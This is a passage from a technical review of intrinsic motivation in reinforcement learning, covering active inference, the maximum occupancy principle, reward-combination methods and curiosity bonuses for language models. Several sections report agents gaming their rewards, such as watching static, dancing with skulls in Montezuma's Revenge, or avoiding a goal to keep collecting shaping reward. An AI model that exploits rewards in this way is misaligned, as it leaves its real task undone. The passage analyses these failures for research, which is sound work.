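If only one step remains, the known route is better, because it pays 0.6 and the new one pays 0.5 on average. With ten steps left, staying with the known route earns 6. If the robot tries the new route, it earns 0.5 on average in the first step. Half the time it then continues with a payoff of 1 for nine steps, and half the time it goes back to 0.6 for nine steps:

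$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9 \times 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9 \times 0.6) = 7.7$$

Trying the new route is worth 1.7 more than staying with the known one, although no term in the sum rewards learning. More generally, if the new route is good with probability $p$ and $n$ steps remain, the robot should try it when

$$p > \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4n}$$

With ten steps left, a 14 percent chance that the new route is better is enough to justify trying it. With a hundred steps left, 2 percent is enough. A robot will therefore look very curious at the start of a long job and less so near the end. It also ignores facts that would not change what it does. If the known route paid 1.2, for example, the robot would never try the new one. It likewise has no reason to watch static on a television.

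Because the state here includes the agent's beliefs, testing whether a reward depends on learning no longer separates the two kinds of motivation. Exploration becomes ordinary reward-seeking in a larger problem. Gershman notes that one can move hunger into the environment's state in the same way, and can rewrite even an agent that picks its own goals as an ordinary agent with a larger state. Whether an agent has one kind of motivation or two can therefore depend partly on how someone describes it.

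*Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation*, a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which agents trained only on reward developed something like curiosity. The researchers trained agents to collect rewards in two rooms joined by a corridor. The poorer room contained an object that gave no reward itself but unlocked the richer room when visited. The object and its position changed from trial to trial, so the agents had to learn to approach whichever object was unfamiliar. Several kinds of neural network learned this. The researchers call the result an intrinsic preference, but visiting the unfamiliar object had led to reward throughout training, so the agents may have learned to value it only as a means to reward. A better test would be whether they still approach new objects when these no longer unlock anything.

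The most obvious difficulty with planned exploration is the amount of computation it requires. Suppose the robot has 20 unfamiliar cupboards, and its belief about each is "untested", "good" or "bad". It would have to plan for $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of beliefs, and far more if one trial isn't enough to judge a cupboard. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) notes that Bayesian models handle the trade-off between exploring and exploiting naturally, but the paper uses an approximation that adds a reward for information gain. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) also treats intrinsic motivation within the Bayes-adaptive framework. So a designer who starts with exploration as a means to an end may still write a separate learning signal into the reward.

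An exploration bonus of this kind should shrink as the agent learns, because it stands in for a calculation that would favour less exploration as the agent's knowledge grew. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the agent away from the best policy for the task. Designers can also choose bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

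A bonus may not lead the agent to the most informative experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that produces random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so playing teaches it nothing about how the machine works.

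Viteri and colleagues prove that rewards for rare observations, surprising observations and empowerment can all lead the agent to play instead of inspecting. With the surprise reward, this is true at every discount factor below 1, and with the count-based reward, whenever the score covers at least 64 steps. The proofs concern the policies that collect the most reward, so slow learning is not the cause. One reward that does better is total information gain without discounting, which always favours a policy that explores strictly better by their measure if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent considers each of them possible. But their measure counts evidence whether or not the agent has a use for it, and a planner whose task had nothing to do with the alarm would have no reason to inspect it.

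The argument has another weakness that faster computers would not fix. In the example with the two routes, the robot already knew what it might gain from the new route and how long the job would last. A beginner often cannot tell what a piece of knowledge will be useful for. In the box world with delayed food, a planner would have had a reason to find the boxes early only if it initially believed that food might appear in them later. A designer can put this knowledge into the agent's beliefs or into its reward, and evolution seems to have put at least some of it into the reward.

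The evidence from animals and children that Singh and colleagues summarise counts against the idea that each animal learns during its own life to value exploration as a means to things like food or comfort. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward usually fades. These findings don't show that an artificial agent needs a separate reward for exploring, because a designer could give it suitable initial beliefs.

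Gershman proposes a middle way. His agent chooses its own goals by reusing the error signal from ordinary reward learning, which is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. The score for a goal $g$ is the discounted sum of future errors, and almost all the terms cancel:

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g$ is the true value of pursuing the goal from state $s$ under the agent's policy, and $\hat V_g$ is the agent's estimate, which stays fixed during the calculation. Suppose the kitchen robot estimates the value of stacking plates at 0.5, but the true value is 0.8. The goal scores 0.3, and this score falls to zero as the estimate approaches the true value, so the robot moves on to something else.

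This would explain open-ended learning with mechanisms that a reward-driven agent already has. But it does not derive curiosity from needs, because the goals can be arbitrary. One of Gershman's human examples is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Gershman presents the idea as a framework, not yet a practical algorithm.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It tries to derive both needs and curiosity from one quantity, called free energy, and treats neither as more basic.

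An agent in this theory has a model that assigns probabilities to what it will observe. Its surprise at an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Surprise is often too hard to compute, so the agent minimises variational free energy, an upper bound on it. The theory also expresses preferences as probabilities. For example, if a robot's model assigns a high probability to its battery being healthy, a low reading has high surprise, and the robot acts to avoid it.

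When the agent compares plans, it uses expected free energy, since it has not yet made the observations. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) splits this quantity, for a plan $\pi$ and a future time $\tau$, into two terms:

$$G(\pi,\tau) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p(o_\tau)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_\tau \mid o_\tau,\pi)\,\|\,q(s_\tau \mid \pi)\big)\Big]$$

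The agent prefers plans with low $G$. The first expectation is the pragmatic value of the plan, which is high when the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. The second is its epistemic value, the expected information gain about the hidden state $s_\tau$. Both have a minus sign, so the agent can lower $G$ by meeting its needs or by learning.

Suppose the kitchen robot's preferences concern only its battery, with probability 0.9 for a healthy reading and 0.1 for a low one. A low reading is then about 3.2 bits worse than a healthy one. Looking behind a door that is equally likely to hide a pantry or a broom cupboard gives 1 bit of information. The robot will look if looking raises the chance of a low battery by less than about 32 percentage points. If the designer changes the preferences to 0.99 and 0.01, the limit drops to about 15 points. The designer's choice of preferences therefore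 also determines how much risk the robot will take to learn something, without a separate weight for curiosity.

If expected free energy can be derived from variational free energy, needs and curiosity are two parts of one aim. Critics question this derivation, because variational free energy concerns observations already made. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) argues that its natural extension to the future is a different quantity, the free energy of the future, which has no information-seeking term. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain, so on this analysis the agent's curiosity is built into the definition rather than derived.

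*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the same criticism by setting conditions for any free energy of the future. One is that it should bound the log probability of future observations under the model, since such a bound is what makes ordinary free energy useful. The work concludes that expected free energy fails these conditions. According to *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), this matters because the theory's basic claim is that agents minimise variational free energy. Without a link between the two quantities, nobody can claim that an agent minimising expected free energy also minimises variational free energy.

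The literature contains four formulations of expected free energy. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) describes an attempt to derive all four from a single definition. One possible definition has a justification, but only two of the formulations follow from it. All four follow from another definition, which so far has no justification.

*A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) defends the link with a theorem. It starts from variational free energy and adds two kinds of assumption to the agent's model: a preference prior, which describes the states the agent wants, and epistemic priors. With the right choice of these, minimising variational free energy also minimises expected free energy, together with a term for the complexity of the agent's beliefs. One of the epistemic priors is

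$$\tilde p(u) \propto \exp\big(H[q(x \mid u)]\big)$$

where $u$ is a sequence of actions and $x$ the states that follow. It makes a plan more probable in advance if its outcome is more uncertain.

The theorem addresses the objection that no derivation exists, but it doesn't derive curiosity from free energy alone. The designer includes the epistemic priors to produce the information-seeking term, and so still builds in curiosity as an assumption about which plans are likely. Even with a perfect derivation, the two terms would behave differently. The epistemic term falls to zero when the agent has nothing left to learn, while the pragmatic term remains as long as the agent has preferences.

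### Food as a means to variety

Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse the usual derivation. In their theory, the maximum occupancy principle, an agent's only final aim is to have as varied a future as possible. Food has value only because an agent that starves has no further choices.

The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) gives two main reasons for making variety the top-level objective. The first is that a series of goals, each serving a further one, must end in a single objective to avoid a regress. A person may look for a well because she is thirsty, and thirst may matter because of some further goal. The second is that an agent that maximises a fixed reward eventually settles into a fixed routine, whereas animals that have had enough to eat keep moving and exploring. Rats, for example, prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with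 freely available food.

The measure of variety is entropy. From state $s$, an agent with policy $\pi$ maximises

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)\,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is in its current state, and the second measures how uncertain the next state is after the action. The weights satisfy $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \geq 0$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

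Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the kitchen robot can move in four directions. Choosing evenly among them gives 2 bits per step, for a discounted total of 20 bits if it can continue forever. A robot with a flat battery can only stay where it is, which gives 0. If its battery will last ten more steps, wandering until it runs out yields 13.0 bits. The charger is three steps away by a fixed route, which gives no entropy. For simplicity, assume the battery never runs down again after the robot reaches the charger. Going there immediately yields 14.6 bits, and wandering for seven steps first yields 17.4. The robot therefore behaves as if it gets hungry when its battery is low, although its objective has no term for charge.

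*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports that simulated agents prefer places with many possible next states and avoid states they can never leave. An agent may choose a room where it can reliably get food over one that offers more immediate variety. The 2026 review describes agents that vary their movements but take almost fixed routes to food and avoid danger. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that these agents look goal-directed because they give up some variety now for more later.

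*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the theory to agents that cannot observe the full state and must rely on beliefs about it. It compares these agents with ones based on active inference and on empowerment, which both tended to stay at a single food source.

The 2026 review also presents other theories as variations on this formula. With a negative $\beta$, which makes predictable transitions more valuable, the formula approximates empowerment. If the states are states of knowledge and $\beta$ is large, the agent approximately maximises information gain. The review obtains the free energy principle by dropping the action entropy and adding a strong penalty for being far from the target states. But such a penalty is a need, and the free energy principle was supposed to explain needs without assuming them.

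The simulations show that behaviour resembling hunger can come from an objective without a hunger term. But the result depends on how the modeller describes death. In the example above, a robot with a flat battery has only one available action. If the modeller instead lets the robot keep choosing among four commands that no longer do anything, it still collects 2 bits per step and has no reason to charge. The designer therefore still specifies the need, but through the list of available actions instead of the reward function.

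When $\beta$ is above zero, an agent can also increase its score by watching a random screen, which provides variety but no knowledge. Viteri and colleagues built a five-state world in which one starting action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. With both weights at 1, the best policies under the occupancy principle, among those that depend only on the current state, choose this action only a third of the time. The principle may therefore explain restless movement better than it explains curiosity.

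The two reasons for putting variety at the top are not decisive either. Any final objective would stop the regress, and the review mentions survival as an alternative. The prediction that a reward-maximising agent will settle into a fixed routine applies to an agent that has finished learning in a world that doesn't change. An agent whose needs rise and fall, or who keeps meeting new situations, can vary its behaviour while maximising reward.

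Some evidence about eating would also be hard to explain if food were only a means to a longer and more varied future. Singh and colleagues note that animals eat food that does nothing obvious for their bodily needs, and have taste preferences even when they are not hungry. A defender could reply that evolution built in a liking for food as a shortcut, because animals cannot calculate all their future paths. But supporters of needs give the same reply when children explore without any benefit in view. It makes food rewarding in itself, so the animal again has two built-in kinds of reward.

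The theory of Moreno-Bote and colleagues can explain why the kitchen robot would charge its battery, but not why it would sort fruit. Whether the apples are in the right container makes almost no difference to how many paths are open to the robot, so its owner would still have to reward it for sorting.

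## Putting both kinds of signal into one reward function

A designer who can't derive one kind of motivation from the other has to combine two signals. According to Aubret and colleagues, the main way to do this is a weighted sum. For the kitchen robot it is

$$r = r_{\text{need}} + \beta\, r_{\text{learn}}$$

where $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. Most experiments on such sums use a task reward, such as a game score, in place of the need signal, but the arithmetic is the same.

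### How the sum fails

Suppose the weight is 1, a new object gives a learning reward of 3 divided by the square root of the number of visits, and charging from 70 to 80 percent gives a reward of 1. A robot that compares only the next reward examines the object first, because the object gives 3 on the first visit and still gives 1.06 on the eighth. The ninth visit gives exactly 1, the same as charging, and after that charging is better. One object delays charging only briefly, but 40 new objects can delay it for 360 visits.

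A screen of static is worse. If the learning reward is prediction error, the screen might give 3 at every step, forever. Charging from 60 to 70 percent also gives 3, and charging from 50 to 60 gives 5, so the robot watches until its battery has fallen below 60 percent. It eventually charges because the reward for charging grows as the battery drains. But sorting a piece of fruit gives 1 whether there are two pieces on the counter or two hundred, so the robot never sorts while the screen is on. Planning ahead doesn't help, since with a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever is worth 30 and sorting forever is worth 10.

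No single weight makes the robot examine new objects but ignore the screen. If the weight is below one third, the screen gives less reward than a piece of fruit. But a new object gives no more on its first visit than the screen does, so the robot ignores both as long as there is fruit to sort.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) shows this failure in a small grid world. The agent earned a task reward of 1 for each step it spent at a spot near the top. Coloured dots appeared in new positions along a corridor at the bottom at the start of every episode. The dots earned no task reward, but their changing positions kept triggering a novelty bonus. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus did worse at the task than one trained on the task reward alone.

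They then compared the two kinds of training on 61 Atari games. The bonus was random network distillation, which works as a rough substitute for visit counts. The agent with the bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the agent without it, so on average the bonus made almost no difference. It raised scores a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge* and lowered them in *James Bond*.

Tuning the weight separately for each game doesn't clearly solve this. On a smaller set of games, no weight was consistently better. Making the two rewards about equal in size helped in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. The best weight was also hard to guess, since a large novelty weight did better than a small one in *James Bond*, which researchers regard as easy to explore.

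Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, subtract a weighted "homeostatic" term from a reward for prediction error. Despite its name, the term is the error of a second model, which also knows the agent's next action, and has nothing to do with needs such as battery charge. The agent gets the most reward where the first model fails and the second succeeds. They interpret this as a preference for familiar situations that are still hard to predict. In a simulated area with three rooms, a larger weight on this term gave more accurate predictions, with an error of 0.87 at the largest weight. Random movement did slightly better, at 0.67, because every episode started in a random place. When every episode started in the bottom room, random movement reached the top room far less often than the trained agents did.

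### Reducing the weight over time

Many designers start with a large weight on the bonus and reduce it during training. If the weight reaches zero, the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. The bonus then no longer affects which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy in the remaining time.

If the kitchen robot's learning weight halves every day, the screen gives a reward of 3 on the first day, 1.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third, when sorting becomes more rewarding. If the owner buys a better fruit container on the third day, it also gives only 0.75 at first, so the robot ignores it until the fruit is gone. A fixed schedule therefore suits a kitchen where everything unfamiliar is there from the start.

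On the Atari games, Chen and colleagues found that a steadily falling weight did better than a constant one but worse than their own method, which adjusts the balance automatically. In *Carnival*, for instance, their method shifted towards exploration near the end of training, which a falling weight can't do, and the score jumped at the same time.

### Separate value estimates and separate policies

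The return from a sum of two rewards equals the sum of their two returns. An agent can therefore estimate the value of each signal separately and add the estimates:

$$V(s) = V_{\text{task}}(s) + V_{\text{learn}}(s)$$

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats the two signals differently, for example by giving each its own discount factor. Suppose the robot gets a learning reward of 3 from a cupboard of new things after four steps. That reward is worth about 2 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.19 at 0.5. With the lower factor for learning and the higher one for sorting, the robot looks at new things nearby but doesn't cross the house for them, and it can still plan its sorting far ahead.

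The other difference is that Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue past the end of a game, while the return from the game's own points stops there. They give the example of Alice, who tries a difficult jump in a video game because she suspects there is a secret room. If "game over" cut off all her future reward, she would be too cautious to try, but she only has to replay the beginning.

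The benefit of separate estimates came from using different settings for points and novelty. When both returns stopped at the end of a game, a single estimate did slightly better than two. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, while also raising the one for novelty made it worse. When the novelty return continued past "game over", the agent explored more rooms, but its average score stayed about the same.

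With these settings the agent averaged about 8,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the same algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497. With the bonus, it scored 8,666 instead of 105 in *Private Eye* and 1,859 instead of 0 in *Venture*. Scores in *Gravitar* and *Solaris* were similar with and without the bonus, and neither agent earned any points in *Pitfall!*. All six games are hard to explore, so the results are consistent with the 0.49 that Chen and colleagues found over a much broader set of games.

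Separate estimates don't limit the bonus, however. Once the agent had collected all the points it reliably could, it often began to play with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The kitchen robot might similarly balance glasses on the edge of the counter after sorting the fruit.

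A designer can also train two policies. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) describes an exploring policy that collects all the experience and learns from the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and a second policy that learns from the same experience using only the task reward. The bonus therefore can't change the second policy's objective. Because the second policy has to learn from actions it would not have chosen, it needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from another policy's behaviour. It also learns little about situations that the exploring policy never visits.

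Chen and colleagues tested an adapted version in which the exploring policy had to stay close to the task policy. Across all 61 games, it was no better than a well-scaled sum. In the games where novelty helps most, it averaged only 1.5 times the task-only agent's score on their normalised scale. The sum averaged several hundred times that agent's score, a ratio this large because the task-only agent scores almost nothing in some of these games. Staying close to a policy that had found no reward probably prevented much of the exploration. Even a successful version would protect only the final policy, because the exploring policy handles the owner's glasses during training.

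### Making curiosity give way

The automatic method that Chen and colleagues propose treats the task as a constraint. Among the policies that earn as much task reward as possible, the agent should pick the one with the highest sum of task reward and bonus. Nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance, so the method trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its performance as the standard. The first policy learns from

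$$r = (1+\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{learn}}$$

If this policy earns less task reward than the second one, the method raises $\alpha$, which makes the task count for more. If this policy earns more, exploration seems to be helping with the task, and the method lowers $\alpha$. The kitchen robot would leave the screen once $\alpha$ rose above 2, since a piece of fruit would then be worth more than 3.

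In the world with the coloured dots, $\alpha$ fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million. The agent did better than one trained on the plain sum and slightly better than one trained on the task reward alone. On the Atari games, it had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the task-only agent, and in the games where novelty helps, it did about as well as the agent trained on the sum. With an exact solution, the agent would never lose task reward for the sake of novelty, but the working algorithm is approximate and relies on the two policies behaving similarly. The constraint also covers only the reward the policies earn, so it doesn't prevent the robot from causing damage while it learns.

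Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, put needs ahead of curiosity in a different way. An agent could follow a strict ranking, in which learning matters only when two actions serve the needs equally well. With continuous measurements such ties almost never happen, so curiosity would hardly ever count. Their method, C-MORE, uses a softer priority. It estimates the value $V_k$ of each objective separately and chooses the action with the highest

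$$V = -\sum_k \exp\big(-(V_k - c_k)\big)$$

The constant $c_k$ is roughly the value that objective $k$ must reach before the others become equally important. Al-Husaini and Rolf use 5 for each need and 0 for curiosity. When every objective is at 0, a small gain for a need counts about 148 ($e^5$) times as much as the same gain for curiosity. When the need has reached 5 and curiosity is still at 0, the two gains count equally.

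The formula also limits how much learning can compensate for a drop in the battery objective. Suppose the battery objective is at 5 and the learning objective at 0, so that $V = -1 - 1 = -2$. If the battery objective drops to 4, its term alone becomes −2.72, and no amount of learning can bring $V$ back to −2 because the learning term can never rise above 0. Enough learning could make up for a drop of 0.6, however.

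Al-Husaini and Rolf compared C-MORE with a weighted sum in two grid worlds, of 7 by 7 and 7 by 20 squares. The agent had to maintain its energy, which fell by 0.1 with every move, and its physical health, which some squares restored and others damaged. It also received a reward for visiting squares it had rarely visited. The researchers added the two needs together in half of the tests and kept them separate in the rest. Each test had ten runs of 100,000 steps. The table gives the share of steps in which the agent's total reward for the first need was clearly negative.

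| Test | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, needs added together | 44% | 1% |
| Small grid, needs separate | 97% | 2% |
| Large grid, needs added together | 91% | 2% |
| Large grid, needs separate | 97% | 10% |

C-MORE also explored well, finding the most rewarding squares faster in the small grid and about as often in the large one. Part of the large contrast in the table probably comes from the scale of the novelty reward, which could reach almost 8 per step, while the best square in the large grid gave 3 towards each need. A sum with a small enough weight on novelty would have neglected the needs less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a soft priority works without careful scaling than that every weighted sum fails.

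### Bonuses that cancel out

All these methods accept that the bonus pulls the agent away from its task and try to contain the effect. Another approach is to write the bonus so that it can't change the best policy at all. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which says how promising each state is, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. This is potential-based shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over $w$ steps:

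$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^w\,\Phi(s_w) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term on the right goes to zero as $w$ grows, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. All policies start in the same state, so the bonus shifts their returns by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

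A plain bonus for approaching something lacks this protection. If the robot earns 3 whenever it moves closer to the fruit and loses nothing when it moves away, it can earn reward by rocking back and forth. With a potential, the robot loses the reward it gained from approaching when it moves away again.

Homeostatic reward looks very much like a shaping term. The robot's reward for charging is the fall in its drive, $D(s) - D(s')$. If the potential is $\Phi = -D$, the shaping term is $D(s) - \gamma D(s')$, and so

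$$D(s) - D(s') = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,D(s')$$

Charging from 4 to 5 tenths, for example, lowers the squared drive from 16 to 9. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the shaping term is 7.9 and the penalty is 0.9, which leaves a reward of 7. The shaping term doesn't affect the best policy, so the penalty of $1-\gamma$ times the next drive is the only part of homeostatic reward that gives the robot a lasting reason to look after its battery.

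This matters when a designer adds the battery signal to a task reward, because the penalty shrinks as the robot gives more weight to future reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for staying at zero charge is 6.4 per step. At 0.99 it is 0.64, which is less than the reward for sorting one piece of fruit per step. The robot would still charge, because a flat battery would stop it from sorting. But for a variable that doesn't affect the task, such as noise that bothers the neighbours, changing the discount factor could turn a strong need into a weak one even if its weight stayed the same.

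### Which learning bonuses are harmless?

A potential that depends only on the state of the kitchen can't reward learning, because learning changes what the robot knows and may leave the kitchen as it was. *BAMDP Shaping* extends the idea to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, including everything it has observed:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

Its main theorem concerns an agent that plans its learning optimally, given its initial beliefs. A bonus of this form leaves the optimal plan unchanged in every problem, while any other bonus makes the agent explore too much or too little in at least one problem.

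Suppose $\Phi$ is the number of different objects that the robot has examined, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Examining one more object adds 0.9 to the bonus on that step. It also subtracts 0.1 on every later step, because the higher count enters both terms of the formula. The discounted total of these losses is 0.9, which cancels the gain. A perfect planner therefore gains nothing from the bonus and examines the object only if doing so helps with the fruit or the battery. The bonus can still help an ordinary learning algorithm, which doesn't work out how useful new information will be and needs an incentive to seek it.

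In one experiment, an agent chose between two levers, which paid out 10 percent and 90 percent of the time. An outer training process shaped how the agent learned, within ten pulls, which lever was better. To discourage the agent from trying both levers for too long, the researchers rewarded it for pulling whichever lever had paid out first. Giving this reward directly produced agents that stuck with the worse lever if it happened to pay first. Using the same signal as a potential sped up training, and the agents still ended with the best strategy.

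*BAMDP Shaping* proves a second result for the more common case, in which designers train a policy in the ordinary way and don't have an agent that plans its own learning. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the best policy under the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. Such a potential must at some point almost stop rising, and then the bonus can favour one policy over another by only a tiny amount.

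In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, the potential was the number of different levers tried so far. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and in the end it always pulled the rewarded one. An agent with a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

The researchers also used a standard problem in which a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting this reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed the problem but didn't speed up learning. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential removed the problem and also sped up learning.

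Prediction error doesn't satisfy the second result, since it can rise and fall forever while the agent watches a screen of static. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests splitting it into two potentials. The first is the error of a fixed model, which marks unfamiliar places. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved on a fixed set of examples, which watching static can't keep improving. A designer can replace the fixed model and the examples, but only between episodes.

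The second result requires the potential to have an upper limit, so it does not cover the simplest open-ended drives. If new objects keep arriving in the house, for example, the number of objects examined can grow without limit. With $n$ objects examined, the designer could instead use $n/(n+1)$ as the potential, which never reaches 1. The guarantee then holds, but only because later discoveries add almost nothing. The first object raises the potential by 0.5 and the tenth by only 0.009. To keep the robot learning even when its task does not require it, the designer needs a bonus that changes the best policy.

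### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning face a similar shortage of reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that usually only the final answer earns a score, so a model may have to find a long chain of correct steps before it has anything to learn from. It lists five remedies, one of which is to reward novelty and curiosity. Two of the others, searching systematically through alternative chains of reasoning and starting with easier problems, don't need an extra reward.

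Exploration bonuses that work in games are hard to transfer to language models. Almost every long answer is unique, so visit counts mean little. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) adds that methods such as random network distillation need extra networks, which complicate training at this scale. It derives its bonus from the model's own internal representations. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried grouping similar answers and counting how many fell into each group. Most answers fell into the same few groups or neighbouring ones, so the counts couldn't distinguish a new line of reasoning from an old one.

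Dai and colleagues then used the model's surprise at its own answer. The bonus $B$ is the average, over the words or word parts of the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each. The full reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; a\,B\right)$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight that changes during training, $a$ sets the scale of the bonus, and $\kappa$ limits its size relative to the ordinary reward $r$. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, $\kappa$ is 4 and the weight is 1. Right answers then earn between 1 and 1.25, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.75. A strange wrong answer can never earn more than a right one, which is the purpose of the limit. Among wrong answers, the confident ones earn least.

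They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks. The bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for school students, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent. The model with the bonus improved more slowly at first, then overtook the one without it. It also remained more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, while the model with ordinary training lost this difference.

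The gain depended on reducing the bonus's weight over time. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the shape of the decline, and the best result came from keeping it high at first and then cutting it abruptly. A second bonus, based on how much several value estimates disagreed, raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 estimates but made almost no difference with two. These results come from one small model and one type of problem, and gaps of a point or two could partly be due to chance.

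The limit on the bonus is also weaker than it looks, because the main training method rescales rewards. It generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong and the bonus leaves them with rewards of −0.98, −0.96 and −0.94, the results are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. That is roughly as strong a signal as the model gets from a group with both right and wrong answers, so on the hardest questions it may learn mostly from the bonus. This could be useful, since its usual answers have failed, but it could also teach the model to write odd answers.

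*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) keeps the bonus further from the objective. It strengthens the training signal at each point in the model's answer according to how uncertain the model is there, up to a limit. Training treats the uncertainty as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly push the model to become more uncertain. The paper reports substantial improvements, including when the model has many attempts at each problem.

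### Is it worth keeping the signals separate?

The simplest reason to separate the two signals is auditing. If the kitchen robot's log shows only a total of 3 per step, the owner can't tell whether the robot is sorting quickly or watching static. If the log has separate columns, with 0 for sorting and 3 for learning, the owner can see that the robot isn't sorting. The designer only has to record the signals separately and can still train the robot on their sum.

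Tuning or removing the learning reward takes more than adding the two signals together. Al-Husaini and Rolf object that an agent trained on a sum learns an inseparable mixture of its incentives. If the robot has a single value estimate, a designer who changes the weight on the learning reward has to wait while the robot relearns that estimate. If it has a separate estimate for each reward, the designer can reduce or drop the learning estimate immediately. The robot still needs some further training, because the remaining estimate describes how well the task goes under the old, curious behaviour.

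The main drawback is the number of extra settings. Dai and colleagues' bonus needs a weight, a schedule, a scale and a limit, and C-MORE needs a constant for each objective. Chen and colleagues designed their method to avoid tuning, but it has its own starting value and step size. The improvement was also less consistent when they used it with another curiosity reward.

Separate signals can also interact in ways that are hard to predict from either one alone. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, even though opening easier-to-find doors would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues report that the bonus for reaching new places was too small to outweigh those points, so their agent rarely stumbled on the right strategy. A larger bonus might have solved this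 but worsened the agent's habit of dancing with the skulls.

Using different rules for each signal can also create new loopholes. Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue after "game over", but they could not safely do the same for points. If they had, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose, and repeat this forever. The kitchen robot could do the same if its sorting reward resets each morning and its learning reward includes whatever happens when it tips the bowls back onto the counter.

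Recording the signals separately takes little extra work and has no obvious drawback. Whether to train on them separately depends on what the designer wants from the bonus. If the agent should learn only as much as its task requires, a potential with an upper limit has the best guarantee, while reducing the bonus's weight over time is simpler and has some experimental support. If the agent should keep learning beyond that point, the designer has to decide how much task performance it may give up, and a soft priority or a constraint expresses that decision more clearly than a single weight.

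## Directing open-ended learning towards what people want

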